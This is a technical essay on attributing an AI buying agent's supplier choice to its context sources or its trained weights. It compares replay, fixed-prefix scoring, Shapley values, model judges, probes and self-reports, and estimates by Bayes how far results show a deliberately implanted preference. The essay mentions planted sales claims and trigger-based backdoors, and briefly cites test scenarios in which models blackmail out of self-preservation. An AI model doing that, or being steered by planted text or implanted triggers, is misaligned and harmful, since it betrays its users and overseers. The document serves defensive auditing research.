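Some errors would pass all of these checks. Even accurate scores can omit the main cause if every test keeps it in place, as may happen with a line in the system prompt or the agent's written reasoning. The planted texts also cover only the kinds of influence the manufacturer thought of. A method that reliably finds sales claims might miss an ordinary phrase that acts as a trigger, and the manufacturer can't plant such a phrase without already knowing the trigger.

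## Decisions that build up over many steps

Keeping the agent's written reasoning in place during a test distorts the result most when the agent takes many steps before it acts. An agent that buys valves may search, read, write a plan, search again and summarise its findings before it places an order. By then the agent has written much of the text in its context, and a source it read early on may affect the order only through that text.

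### How a source acts through the agent's own text

Suppose the manufacturer's agent first searches for valve suppliers and gets the review. It then writes a note: "Alder delivers fastest, so I will use Alder unless it costs far more." After that it looks up Birch's prices and calls Alder's tool.

The manufacturer could remove the review, leave the note in place and recompute the probability of the tool name. It could also return to the point where the review arrived and let the agent carry on without it. These invented figures, with Alder and Birch as the only options, show how far apart the two results can be:

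| | Agent writes a note favouring Alder | Alder chosen after such a note | Alder chosen after any other note | Alder chosen overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the review | 80% | 98.0% | 20% | 82% |
| Without the review | 30% | 97.8% | 20% | 43% |

With the recorded note held fixed, removing the review lowers the log-odds of Alder only from 3.89 to 3.79, which on its own would make the review look almost irrelevant. But when the agent writes a new note, removing the review lowers the log-odds from 1.54 to −0.27, and Birch becomes the more likely choice.

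A source can also affect an agent's choice by shaping a later search query. *Bridge Evidence* (Mukhopadhyay, Ghosh and Chatterjee, 2026) describes an agent that had to name the political party of Hawaii's sixth governor. It retrieved a passage that identified the governor as Linda Lingle but didn't mention her party, then put her name into its next query and found the party. Attributing the final answer would credit the text that states the party, although the agent would not have known whose party to look up without the earlier passage. Similarly, a page that only mentions Alder could lead the manufacturer's agent to search for Alder's valves and never look at Birch's.

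### Fixed-prefix scoring and replay

Fixed-prefix scoring changes a source, keeps everything else before the final call the same, and recomputes the probability of that call. Replay changes the source at the step where it arrived and runs the agent again from there.

Mahale (2026), in *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions*, defines the corresponding quantities for a changed step, and the same definitions work for a removed source:

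direct effect = outcome with the change and later steps as recorded − recorded outcome

total effect = outcome with the change and later steps decided again − recorded outcome

mediated effect = total effect − direct effect

The direct effect of the review shows whether the agent still depended on it when calling the tool. The total effect shows whether the order would have been different without the review, which is usually what the manufacturer wants to know. Most of the review's effect passes through the note.

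Fixed-prefix scoring takes two model calls per source and needs no working tools, so it suits guardrails that check a tool call before it runs and have little time for slower methods. But fixing the prefix can put the model in a situation that would rarely arise. Without the review, the agent would write a note favouring Alder in only 30% of runs, yet the test assumes it always would. In an artificial example of Mahale's, the agent would produce the recorded continuation only about one time in ten after the change. Mahale recommends reporting this probability next to the direct effect.

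Replay takes much more computation. Detecting a fall from 82% to 43% takes about 23 runs per condition by the earlier formula for comparing two rates, and each run includes several model responses and at least one search. Testing ten documents one at a time would take about 250 runs, even if every document had an effect this large.

The manufacturer also has to restore the environment the agent acted in. Liu and Li (2026), in *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories*, rank replay as the strongest of three kinds of evidence about what contributed to an outcome. But they warn that a text record may not be enough to restore hidden state, undo irreversible actions or reproduce an external service that has since changed. For example, Birch may have updated its prices. The manufacturer should keep a copy of the pages its agent can search, because a replayed agent may send queries that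 the original never sent. It should also replace the ordering tools with copies that only record the call, so that replays don't order more valves.

Even a perfect replay can underrate a source. If the agent loses the review, searches again and finds the same claim on another site, the review's total effect will be close to zero. This is also a form of redundancy, but the duplicate was never in the original context.

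Another option is to stop the replay after one step. *Beyond Skill Evolution*, a 2026 paper on how agents manage their context, does this because full reruns take a lot of computation and may diverge for unrelated reasons. It keeps the earlier steps fixed, edits the context at one decision and compares several samples from the original and edited versions. The manufacturer could apply this method to the note instead of the tool call. About 15 notes per condition would be enough to detect the fall from 80% to 30%. Multiplying this 50-point fall by the note's effect on the order (78 points) gives 39 points, the same as the full replay. The shortcut works here because the review has almost no effect except through the note.

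### Randomness between runs

A single replay proves little. In the example, the agent orders from Birch in 18% of runs even with the review, so if it orders from Birch in one run without the review, that may just be chance. The manufacturer needs control replays, which restart from the same step with nothing changed.

In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) use this control to test whether one model can repair another agent's failed run by changing a single action. They restore the simulated environment to its state before that action, then run the agent five times with the new action and five times with the original one. They average the difference in success rates over 62 failures. Five runs per condition would be far too few for one order. If the true rates were 82% and 43%, the estimated difference would have a standard error of about 28 points.

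Mahale uses a four-step chain to show what can go wrong without a control. The first and third steps are irrelevant to the outcome. The second is a retrieval that returns 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the fourth is a tool call that copies the retrieved value nine times in ten. The outcome is the average of the retrieved value and the tool call's value. In the recorded run both were 1, so the outcome was 1. The table gives the average change in the outcome when we redraw each step. Mahale's figures do not include the control replay, but the values in its column can be calculated from the same chain.

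| Step drawn again | Later steps use new random numbers | The same, minus a control replay | Later steps reuse the recorded random numbers | Later steps as recorded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant opening step | −0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieval | −0.50 | −0.45 | −0.50 | −0.25 |
| Irrelevant middle step | −0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tool call | −0.05 | −0.05 | −0.05 | −0.05 |

With new random numbers and no control, the opening step seems exactly as influential as the retrieval, because redrawing the opening step also redraws the retrieval. Reusing the recorded random numbers fixes this but creates another problem. On about one run in ten, the tool call reverses the retrieved value. On those runs, changing the retrieval raises one half of the outcome and lowers the other, so its measured effect is exactly zero. A zero from one recorded run therefore doesn't prove that a step had no influence.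 The control replay avoids this by averaging over what later steps might do, though it estimates a typical effect rather than what happened on that particular run.

Reusing random numbers is also harder with a real language model. Suppose the software names Alder whenever its random number is below Alder's probability, and Birch otherwise. If two runs both use the number 0.85, the software names Alder in the run where Alder's probability is 0.9 and Birch in the run where it is 0.8. That comparison is fair for one token, but once the two runs contain different text, the next random number applies to a different decision in each.

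Runs can diverge quickly after a single action changes. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) reports an experiment that removed a web agent's chosen action from its list of options and ran the agent again. At the next step, the original and changed runs chose the same action in only 28% of cases, and the pages they reached shared about half of their words. Some of this divergence was inevitable, because the change forced the agent to do something else, but when runs differ this much, using the same random numbers in both can hold little constant.

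Setting the temperature to zero, so that the model always takes the most probable token, removes most of the randomness. Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, notes that hosted models' outputs can still vary because of rounding and the way providers batch requests. A local model handling one request at a time with a fixed seed repeated its runs exactly. For hosted models, Shah recommends measuring how often a replay reproduces the recorded action.

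### Following the likelihood of the recorded action

The framework of Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Why Behind the Action*, works from the transcript alone. It first shows the model the transcript one component at a time, where a component is a user message, a tool result, a retrieved memory or something the agent wrote. After each one, it computes the log-probability of the action that the agent eventually took:

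gain of component i = log p(action | components 1 to i) − log p(action | components 1 to i − 1)

Suppose the probability of calling Alder's tool is 0.40 given the request and the tool descriptions, 0.60 after the review, 0.98 after the note and 0.97 after Birch's price page. The gains in log probability are 0.41 for the review, 0.49 for the note and −0.01 for the price page. They add up to the full change, but the note gets the most credit even though the review prompted it. If two reviews made the same claim, the earlier one would probably get most of the credit.

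The framework then scores the sentences within the components that had large gains. It adds each sentence's leave-one-out score to the change in log-probability when the model sees only that sentence instead of the whole context. The probability given the whole context cancels out, which leaves

score = log p(action | sentence alone) − log p(action | context without the sentence)

A sentence repeated elsewhere can therefore still score well if it makes the action likely by itself.

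Qian and colleagues tested the framework on eight transcripts they constructed with Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. In one, an assistant told to be extremely frugal recommended a $1,000 chair. The highest-scoring component was an earlier message in which the user said they earned money with an expensive laptop. The assistant's later response, which recalled that message, also scored highly.

Five people marked the sentences they thought contributed to each action, and the researchers kept only those that all five had marked. The framework's top sentence was among them in 93.75% of cases, compared with 81.25% for both leave-one-out and ContextCite. These percentages match 15 and 13 out of 16, which is a small difference with so few transcripts. The labels also reflect which sentences seemed to people like plausible reasons, so agreement with them doesn't show that the sentences caused the action.

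A larger test gave worse results for the gain score. Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Agent Actions Through Query-Conditioned Attribution*, computed it with three small open models on 1,041 questions about the actions of a GPT-4.1 agent. The component with the largest gain was the labelled source in 26% of cases with one model, 7% with another and 0.1% with the third. Leave-one-out picked out the labelled source in between 32% and 45% of cases. This may not be a fair test of the framework, because the small models had not taken the actions and each question concerned only one aspect of an action. But 0.1% is well below chance, which suggests that some irrelevant component nearly always had the largest gain.

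### Redrawing steps and dividing the credit

Shah's software, Causal Agent Replay, reruns the agent instead of scoring the recorded action. It can intervene on a step in five ways: resample the action from the same model, force a particular action, replace a tool's result, edit the history, or switch to another model from that step onwards. After each intervention, it runs the agent forward several times and reports how the rate of bad outcomes changes, with a confidence interval.

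The software locates the responsible step by redrawing each action in turn and picking the latest step at which redrawing still changes the outcome. Shah calls this step the point of commitment. In the valve example, redrawing only the tool call leaves Alder at 98%, which is indistinguishable from no change with 50 runs. Redrawing the note lowers it to 82%, so the software would pick the note. To find out whether the review caused the note, the manufacturer would still have to replace the review and run the agent again.

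On Mahale's four-step chain, Shah's rule picked the tool call in all 60 recorded runs. When effects were measured with reused random numbers, the retrieval had the largest effect in 52 of those runs. Mahale doesn't count this disagreement as an error, because the rule finds the point where the outcome became settled, while the effect measure finds the step whose own action made the difference. The effect measure is closer to the manufacturer's question, which is what drove the choice.

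Redrawing single steps also miscounts when two steps cause an outcome only together. The software can instead compute Shapley values, with steps as the players. It holds some steps at their recorded actions, redraws the others and measures the rate of bad outcomes. Shah checked this on an artificial run that fails only if two particular steps both go wrong. The published total implies that each went wrong with probability 0.3 when redrawn. Holding neither at its recorded action then gives a failure rate of 0.09, holding one gives 0.3 and holding both gives 1. The exact Shapley value of each step is therefore

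½ × (0.3 − 0.09) + ½ × (1 − 0.3) = 0.455

The software estimated 0.44 and 0.45, and about zero for an irrelevant third step. This confirms that it calculates correctly. Shah tested it only on artificial runs like this one and demonstrated it with simulated tools, so its accuracy on real agents is unknown.

Redrawing has a more serious weakness when the suspected cause is a trained preference. If the model always writes the same note in favour of Alder, redrawing the note will never change it, so the measured effect will be zero even if the note decides the order. Mahale therefore recommends reporting how often the redrawn action differed from the original. If it never differs, the manufacturer has to force a different note.

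Sampling many notes from the model and picking one that favours Birch is better than writing one by hand. *Thought Branches* (Macar, 2025) reports that edits from outside the model had small and unstable effects on its decisions compared with alternatives the model wrote itself. A deleted reason can also come back later in the reasoning, so Macar counts the redraws needed to remove it and measures the effect only when it is fully absent. A redraw can also repeat the meaning of the original sentence, so *Thought Anchors* (2025) compares only redraws that differ in meaning.

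The agent's stated reason may also have had little effect on its choice. Macar found that in test scenarios where models resort to blackmail, sentences about self-preservation had little effect on whether they did. The manufacturer should test whether "Alder delivers fastest" affected the agent's choice before accepting it as the link between the review and the order.

### Deleting each document from a search

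Mukhopadhyay and colleagues applied replay on a large scale. Their agent used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, to answer 1,000 questions from HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions typically require facts from more than one Wikipedia article. It could search up to four times and read up to ten passages per search. The researchers deleted each passage the agent had read at each step, one at a time, and reran the rest of the search at temperature zero, which produced 23,322 comparisons.

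They combined three effects of deleting a passage into one score: how much worse the final answer became, how much less relevant material the next query found, and how many extra turns the agent took. They compared this score with how much the passage helped a model that read only the passage and the question. The rank correlation was −0.026, so a passage's value on its own was almost unrelated to its value to the agent. The researchers call 35.7% of the passages bridge documents because they did not help a model that read them alone, but deleting them made the agent's run worse.

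The 35.7% figure is weaker evidence than it looks. Only 3.3% of passages helped the model when it read them on their own, and 36.9% had a positive replay score. The researchers point out that even if the two measures were unrelated, 35.6% of passages would count as bridge documents. They got a similar correlation, −0.016, when they replaced the single-passage test with search-engine relevance scores.

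The study also ran no control replays. Deleting a passage improved the answer by an average of 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, but individual answers changed by much more in both directions. Some passages may have seemed important only because any change to the context would have led the agent to take different steps. Replacing an irrelevant passage with another irrelevant one would have shown how often this happens.

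The researchers' evidence about search queries is more convincing. Names that helped distinguish relevant passages from irrelevant ones appeared in the agent's next query 6.1% of the time, compared with 1.5% for names found only in irrelevant passages. The manufacturer can look for the same pattern by checking where "Alder" first appeared and whether the agent then searched for it.

### Asking a model to read the transcript

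Replay takes a lot of compute, so many researchers give a transcript to another model and ask it which step was responsible. The best-known test of this approach is Who&When, a 2025 benchmark. According to *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026), it contains 184 failed runs from two agent systems built on GPT-4o, each labelled with the earliest decisive error. Shah cites a best accuracy of about 14% for locating the exact step.

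Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues give separate figures for the benchmark's two parts, one with 126 runs by automatically designed agent teams and the other with 58 runs by a hand-designed team. All but the last row below come from earlier work:

| Way of locating the step | Automatically designed teams | Hand-designed team |
|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 19.1% | 4.2% |
| GPT-4o reads the whole transcript at once | 13.5% | 3.5% |
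| GPT-4o reads it step by step | 15.3% | 8.8% |
| GPT-4o narrows it down by halves | 16.6% | 6.9% |
| Query-conditioned attribution | 23.8% | 15.5% |

Random guessing would also score about 14% over all 184 runs. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and later results are better. *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports 50.0% step accuracy in its own tests, with a filter that removes irrelevant details before a model judges the transcript.

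High scores on such benchmarks can also mislead. Canale and Soulis cite work showing that always naming the last step is correct 67% to 96% of the time on some existing test sets. The same strategy barely beats chance on failures where replay can confirm the decisive step. Their own test scores a diagnosis by whether the fix works, and the best of 13 recent models raised the agent's success rate by 51.3 points over the control. This suggests that current models can often find a useful place to intervene, though Canale and Soulis acknowledge that the error may have begun elsewhere.

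One action can have several sources, so query-conditioned attribution, the method of Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues, looks for the source that answers a particular question. An auditor might ask which policy allowed an order or where its delivery address came from, and the answers would be different parts of the transcript. Small open models compare the recorded action with an alternative that lacks the part the question is about. Gradients show which parts of the transcript affect that comparison most, and the method gives extra weight to text related to the question. If three models rank the same source first, the method accepts it. Otherwise, a fourth model chooses among their leading candidates.

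Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues built a benchmark of 1,396 questions. On the 1,041 used for the main test, their method found the labelled source in 64.5% of cases, against 60.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, the best of the larger models they tested. The method did better than Claude on questions about which policy governed an action (86% against 54%) but worse on questions about where a detail such as an address came from (37% against 68%), mostly because the method picked a later mention of the detail instead of its origin. At least one reviewer flagged 17.6% of the labels, usually because another source was also plausible.

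Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues state that their traces describe evidence in the visible history and do not establish causes inside the model that acted. This limit matters because, in one of their experiments, models that were worse at reproducing the agent's actions were sometimes better at finding the labelled sources. Like a corroborative method, their tracing method would identify the same source for any two models that produced the same transcript, even if only one had a trained preference for Alder.

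### Tracing Alder's order back through the steps

Reading the transcript is still a good way to decide what to test, and a text-matching tool can help with long transcripts. One such tool, *LMLineage* (Hou, Geng and colleagues, 2026), matches each sentence an agent writes to similar passages in its input and carries the source labels forward when later steps reuse the sentence. It attributes whatever the matches don't account for to the model's own knowledge. This is only a convention, because a source can influence a sentence without resembling it.

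The manufacturer can then work as follows:

1. Find the earliest text in which the agent leans towards Alder, such as the note or a search query that names only Alder.
2. Sample that text repeatedly with and without each earlier source, to see which sources prompted it.
3. Replace it with an alternative that the model wrote itself and run the agent forward, to see whether it affected the order.
4. Remove all the sources from the start and replay the whole run alongside control replays.

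The final step measures the sources' total effect, including any influence the manufacturer overlooked when choosing which text to test. If the agent still writes a note favouring Alder without the review, the manufacturer should check the remaining context before attributing the note to the weights, since Alder's tool description contains the same claim about delivery.

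## What a small context share does and does not show

Suppose the manufacturer finds that its three sources hardly mattered. In new invented figures, the log-odds of Alder over Birch are 2.3 with all three sources and 2.2 with none. The context share is 0.1/2.3, or about 4%. If Alder and Birch are the only options, the agent picks Alder 91% of the time with the sources and 90% of the time without them.

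This shows that dropping the three texts would have made almost no difference to the order. The other 96% covers everything the manufacturer left in place, and sometimes also what its test could not detect, so the result does not show that the 96% comes from a preference in the model's weights.

### Other causes of a small share

| Cause | Why the share is small | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
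| Redundant sources | A copy of the claim stays in the context during the test | The score falls when the manufacturer removes every copy together |
| Untested context | The request, the system prompt, the suppliers' names or their order favours Alder | The score without sources changes when the manufacturer edits or reorders these parts |
| Insensitive method | The method gives low scores even to texts that matter | A planted text that is known to change the choice also gets a low score |
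| Fixed reasoning text | The agent's own note in favour of Alder stays in place | The sources matter once the agent writes its reasoning afresh |
| Opposing sources | One source favours Alder and another favours Birch | Removing each source alone produces large changes in opposite directions |
| Knowledge in both the sources and the weights | The model falls back on its training when the text is missing | Removing a claim changes little, but contradicting it changes the choice |

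The manufacturer removed all three sources together, so neither the tool description nor the review could still supply the claim when the other was removed, as happened under leave-one-out. The claim could still appear elsewhere, for example in the agent's memory of an earlier order. Searching the remaining context for it is quick, but a paraphrase is easy to miss.

A test that counts choices can also miss an effect because it has too few runs. Suppose the agent picks Alder in 27 of 30 runs with the sources and 25 of 30 without them. The 95% interval for the change in Alder's share when the sources are removed runs from a rise of 10 percentage points to a fall of 24. The sources could therefore have a large effect even though the result looks like no effect.

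Holding the reasoning text fixed can hide almost all of a source's influence. In the earlier example of the agent's note, the review decided the choice, but the review's share would have been under 3% with the note held fixed.

### When the weights contain the same information

The last cause in the table is the hardest to rule out, because the manufacturer can't delete a fact from the weights the way it can delete a review. Trinh and colleagues instead added knowledge to the weights and compared attributions before and after.

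They illustrate the problem with a programming question. A page of documentation correctly states that a certain function works in version 1 of pandas, a data analysis library. If the model learned this in training, removing the page changes nothing, and the page gets the same near-zero score as an irrelevant one.

The experiment used the same 1,987 multiple-choice cybersecurity questions as the researchers' tests of sufficiency and necessity. Each question came with six passages, three from documents used for fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) and three from documents kept out of it. GPT-4o helped select relevant passages and then joined the six into one continuous text.

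The fine-tuning clearly worked. Without any context, Llama-3-8B's accuracy rose from 42.2% to 76.6%, and Qwen3-8B's rose from 53.8% to 96.8%. Trinh and colleagues then checked whether four attribution methods ranked the passages in the same order before and after fine-tuning. Their measure of agreement is 1 for identical rankings and gives most weight to the top places:

| Method | Llama-3-8B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B |
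|---|---|---|---|
| ContextCite | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.56 |
| TokenShapley | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.46 |
| AttriBoT | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.47 |
| TracLLM | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.37 |

Two unrelated rankings of six passages would score about 0.3 on average, so the lowest figures are close to chance. But some of the disagreement may be noise. ContextCite, for example, tests random subsets and might rank six related passages differently if run twice on the same model. The study doesn't include that comparison.

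Fine-tuning also lowered the scores themselves for ContextCite, AttriBoT and TracLLM, whose scores all depend on the probability of the response. TokenShapley's scores don't depend on it and changed only slightly. The lower scores support Cohen-Wang and colleagues' expectation that sources score low when the model's weights can supply the answer, but they don't show that a low score usually has this cause.

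### Labelling passages by their scores

Trinh and colleagues tested the converse more directly by trying to infer from the scores whether each passage was in the fine-tuning data. They used only questions that the model could answer without context after fine-tuning but not before.

The four methods produce scores and not labels, so the researchers added a rule of their own. For AttriBoT and TokenShapley, a passage counts as "context" if it gets at least an equal share of the total positive score, which is one sixth here, and as "weights" otherwise. For ContextCite and TracLLM, the rule compares two values:

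context value = passage's score / highest score of any passage

weights value = p × (1 − context value)

Here p measures how well the model can produce the response without context, and negative scores count as zero. The passage gets the label with the higher value.

Guessing would label half the passages correctly. The best result was 52%, for TokenShapley on Llama-3-8B. Changing the cut-off between the two labels did not help on either 8-billion-parameter model.

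This is a good reason not to conclude from a low score that the model used its weights. It is weaker evidence that the methods are inaccurate, because the labels record where a passage came from, not whether the model used its context or its weights to answer. A model can use a passage in its context even if it also trained on that passage. It may also answer from its weights when given a passage it didn't train on, because it learned the same fact from another document.

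The questions make the test even harder because the fine-tuned model can answer all of them without context, so its answers may not depend on any of the six passages. Removing an unseen passage could then affect them as little as removing a familiar one, and even perfectly accurate removal scores might not distinguish the two.

The labelling rule also discards information about the size of a passage's effect. Both versions compare the passages with one another, so the highest-scoring passage counts as "context" whenever its score is above zero, however small its effect. Rescaling attention weights to total 100% also discards information about size.

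### What a removal score can answer

Defenders of these methods can reply that a removal score measures something narrower. Cohen-Wang and colleagues want it to reflect how much the response would change without the source. Once fine-tuning has taught the model an answer, the response depends less on the passage, so the score should fall.

Trinh and colleagues, by contrast, think a passage that helps the model reach the correct answer should keep its high score even after the model has learned its content. They distinguish the contribution of a passage's text from that of the knowledge it contains, and argue that current methods measure only the text's contribution. Their standard is closer to corroborative than to contributive attribution.

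The reply defends the methods well, but it limits what the manufacturer can conclude. If accurate scores fall whenever the weights contain the same information, the manufacturer can't tell from a low score whether the agent relied on the review. The 4% share is still useful for deciding whether to clean up the sources, since it shows that doing so would probably not change the order, but it is a poor basis for accusing the model's developer of anything.

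### Knowing a fact and using it

A better test would label each answer by what the model did. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, came closer to this by editing the passages instead of removing them. Their procedure is as follows:

1. Ask a question with five retrieved passages in the context.
2. Find a value, such as a year, that appears in both the answer and the passages.
3. Replace it with a false value throughout the passages, including their titles.
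4. Ask the question again.

If the model now gives the false value, it relied on the passages. If it repeats the original value, which no longer appears in its input, it relied on memory. Across six open models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, 1.2% to 15.7% of the answers with a clear label came from memory.

Abbas and colleagues then measured how well attribution scores separate the two groups. They report the AUC, the probability that a method ranks a random case from one group above a random case from the other, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Leave-one-out scored between 0.54 and 0.67. ContextCite, which they ran on one model, scored 0.51. Removing all the passages together, which is the comparison behind the context share, scored between 0.62 and 0.75. A small share is therefore some evidence that a model answered from memory, but relying on it would misclassify many cases.

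The researchers suggest this is because deleting a passage removes support for every possible answer at once, so the model never has to choose between the passage and its memory. It can still give the same answer from memory or from another passage, so the score barely changes, whichever source the model originally used.

The best signal, with an average AUC of 0.79, compared the model's predictions with and without the passages, looking only at the disputed value. This supports scoring only the tokens that name the supplier. But even this signal mostly showed which facts the model had learned, and a model often doesn't rely on a fact it has learned.

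For 220 of its answers, Qwen2.5-7B could produce the original value without any passages. Removing the passages should matter least in these cases, so many of them would have a small context share. Yet when the passages gave a false value, the model followed them in 191 cases and answered from memory in 29, or 13%. Among the answers it could not produce without passages, the share from memory was 3%. Inferring that the model ignored the passages because it could answer without them would have been wrong in 87% of the 220 cases.

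The same could be true of Alder. The agent might lean towards Alder without the review and still switch to Birch if the review reported that Alder's deliveries were late. In that case the agent takes the review into account, even though removing it does not change the agent's choice.

The 87% figure may not apply to a choice between suppliers, because a preference could be harder to override than a memorized date. The label also depends on the size of the edit. Qwen2.5-7B kept its memorized answer in 4.6% of cases when the researchers moved a year by 2 to 5 years, and in 16.3% when they moved it by 120 to 200 years. A model may read a passage and reject it because the new value is absurd, and the procedure would label its answer as coming from memory. So even this test shows how the model handles a particular conflict, which may differ from how it reached the original answer.

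### Looking inside the model

A model's internal activity might reveal more than its outputs do. In *The Attribution Blind Spot*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) tested nine models from three families on 250 short Wikipedia passages. They treated the half from before March 2017 as part of the training data and the half from after February 2018 as unseen. For each passage, they compared the model's internal state with the passage in the context and without it.

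Standard methods based on the probability a model assigns to a text separated the two groups poorly, with AUCs between 0.55 and 0.60. Comparing the model's outputs with and without the passage did about as badly, with an average AUC of 0.58. Comparing internal states gave AUCs between 0.71 and 0.95. Small differences in output can therefore accompany larger differences in how a model processes familiar and unfamiliar text.

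Yu and colleagues state that training on a passage makes recall possible but does not show that it happened, and that their method cannot determine where a particular answer came from.

Even the link to training is uncertain. The models date from 2024, and their developers very likely trained them on Wikipedia text from after 2018 too, so the method may partly have distinguished older passages from newer ones. It also performed at about chance, with AUCs between 0.48 and 0.55, on MIMIR, another dataset of Wikipedia text. Yu and colleagues think MIMIR's seen and unseen texts come from sources too different to compare, but the failure would also make sense if the original result depended on the age of the passages.

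Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026), in *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, trained probes, simple classifiers that take a model's internal activity as input. To get reliable labels, they built a dataset, AttriWiki, in which each answer could come from only one source. They first asked a model to name people, places and other entities from Wikipedia without showing it the relevant passages. They then deleted the names it knew from the passages, so it had to recall them, and left in the names it didn't know, so it had to read them.

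The probes distinguished recall from reading with F1 scores of up to 0.96, where 1 is perfect. Part of this success came from wording, since classifiers given only the passages' text reached 0.65 to 0.68. When the researchers paired questions that a model could answer from memory with irrelevant passages, the probe still classified 92% of the answers as recall, so it was not simply detecting whether a passage was present.

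In the most relevant cases, where the model knew the answer and the passage also contained it, the probe classified 87.1% of answers as read from the passage. Abbas and colleagues found almost the same percentage by editing passages. The match is probably a coincidence, because the two studies used different questions and measures. But both studies suggest that models tend to use relevant text even when they don't need it.

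Nobody can check the probe's labels in those cases, because both sources were available. The probe was also less accurate when the correct answer appeared in an unrelated passage, scoring 0.72, which suggests that it partly responds to the answer's presence alone. That would be a serious problem for the manufacturer, because Alder's name is always in the context; the agent could not call its tool otherwise. Even if a probe correctly traced the name to the tool list, that would not explain why the agent copied it instead of Birch's. Brink and colleagues also note that each model needs its own probe and that the method works poorly when an answer is not a clear factual name.

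### Asking the agent where its answer came from

The manufacturer could ask the agent whether the choice came from the sources. Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *Context or Knowledge*, studied how models answer such a question. Suppose a model answers "Paris" when asked for the capital of France. If it has just read a document stating this, it reports that the answer came from the document. If the document was irrelevant, it reports that it used its own knowledge.

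The researchers tested whether the model makes up this report afterwards by drawing on the document again. While a model processes text, it stores intermediate results for each token, and later tokens draw on them. After the model had answered, the researchers deleted or replaced the stored results for the document and then asked about the source. The report never changed in any of the four models. When they instead copied in the stored results for the question and answer from another run with identical wording, the report changed every time to match that run.

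A model's report therefore depends on something it recorded while answering, so it is more than a guess after the fact. But Afendulev and colleagues do not claim that such reports are generally accurate, and they used only runs whose initial answers and reports matched what they expected. They also could not tell whether the recorded information shows that the model used the document or only that a relevant document was available. A model can name the capital of France without reading "The capital of France is Paris", so its report that it used that document may mean only that the document was available. The same doubt applies if the agent tells the manufacturer that it relied on the review.

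### From a small share to a preference for Alder

None of these methods can yet establish which route the agent took for a single order. The manufacturer can still investigate the 2.2 that remained without the sources, starting with the parts of the context it hasn't tested.

Suppose Alder's tool came first in the list, and putting Birch's tool first lowers the score without sources from 2.2 to 0.8. The two orders average 1.5, so list order accounts for 0.7 of the original score. The system prompt also contains the line "prefer established suppliers", and removing it lowers the average to 0.6.

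| Condition, without the three sources | Log-odds of Alder over Birch |
|---|---|
| Alder listed first | 2.2 |
| Average of both orders | 1.5 |
| Average of both orders, without the line in the system prompt | 0.6 |

With a score of 0.6, the agent would still choose Alder about 65% of the time, down from the original 90%. Most of what looked like a preference for Alder has another explanation.

These explanations involve the weights too. The model's tendency to pick the first tool comes from training, but it would help Birch just as much if Birch came first, so it isn't a preference for Alder. The line in the system prompt can favour Alder only if the model treats Alder as the more established supplier, and with the sources removed, that probably comes from an association learned in training. The effect then requires both the owner's instruction and the model's knowledge, so it would be arbitrary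 to credit either one with the whole 0.9.

The remaining 0.6 reflects how the model responds to the request and the two names. If the request stresses speed and the model learned in training that Alder delivers quickly, the choice follows from the buyer's wishes and a fact that may be true. If Alder is still ahead when the request doesn't mention speed, a trained preference is the most likely explanation. Parikh's tests suggest that such preferences are common, so the manufacturer needs only moderate evidence to accept one. Running the same context on a reference model would help confirm it.

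### From a trained preference to an implanted one

Concluding further that someone deliberately implanted the preference requires much stronger evidence, because implanted preferences are presumably much rarer than ordinary ones. Bayes' theorem shows how much a small context share supports this conclusion.

Nobody knows how common implanted preferences are, so the following numbers are only illustrative. Suppose that before testing, the manufacturer gives a 1% probability to an implanted preference for Alder. Suppose also that a model with an implanted preference would produce a small context share 60% of the time, and any other model 30% of the time. Then

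P(implanted | small share) = (0.01 × 0.60) / (0.01 × 0.60 + 0.99 × 0.30) = 0.006 / 0.303 ≈ 0.02

A small share raises the probability of an implanted preference from 1% to about 2%. Out of 10,000 such cases, 100 would involve an implanted preference, and 60 of those would have a small share. Of the other 9,900 cases, 2,970 would also have one. Someone who treated every small share as proof of tampering would be wrong about 49 times out of 50.

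The result depends on all three assumptions:

| Probability before the test | Small share if implanted | Small share otherwise | Probability after the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 60% | 30% | 2.0% |
| 10% | 60% | 30% | 18% |
| 1% | 100% | 30% | 3.3% |
| 1% | 60% | 5% | 11% |
| 1% | 20% | 30% | 0.7% |

In the second row, the manufacturer already had a reason for suspicion, for example because a company connected with Alder had supplied part of the training data. That information raises the final probability far more than the context share does. In the third row, an implanted preference always produces a small share, but the probability reaches only 3.3% because so many cases without an implanted preference also produce a small share. In the fourth row, small shares are rare without an implanted preference, as might be true for a supplier that no model had any ordinary reason to favour,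 but the probability is only 11%.

A trained preference for Alder does not prove tampering either, because ordinary and implanted preferences can produce the same log-odds. If the manufacturer already knew that the model had one or the other, a small share might not help at all to tell which. In the calculation above, the small share is evidence of tampering mainly because it makes a trained preference of any kind more likely.

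For the same reason, repeating the test on more orders adds little to the first result. Each small share in the first row doubles the odds of an implanted preference, so ten independent results would double the odds ten times and raise the probability from 1% to 91%. But the orders all come from the same model, and if it favours Alder because Alder is well known, the share could be small in all ten.

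A small share can even be evidence against an implanted preference, as in the last row of the table. If the preference depends on a trigger in Alder's tool description, removing the description also removes the trigger, and the log-odds fall sharply. If most implanted preferences worked this way, they would produce small shares less often than ordinary preferences do, so finding a small share should make the manufacturer slightly less suspicious.

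## What a large context share does and does not show

Implanted preferences that depend on a trigger in the sources will often produce large context shares, but so will honest reviews, useful price lists and misleading sales claims. With the figures in the last row of the previous table, a share that isn't small would raise the probability of an implanted preference only from 1% to about 1.1%. A large share shows that the agent's lean towards Alder depended on the sources, but not whether the model is sound or whether anyone manipulated the agent.

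### One page and two models

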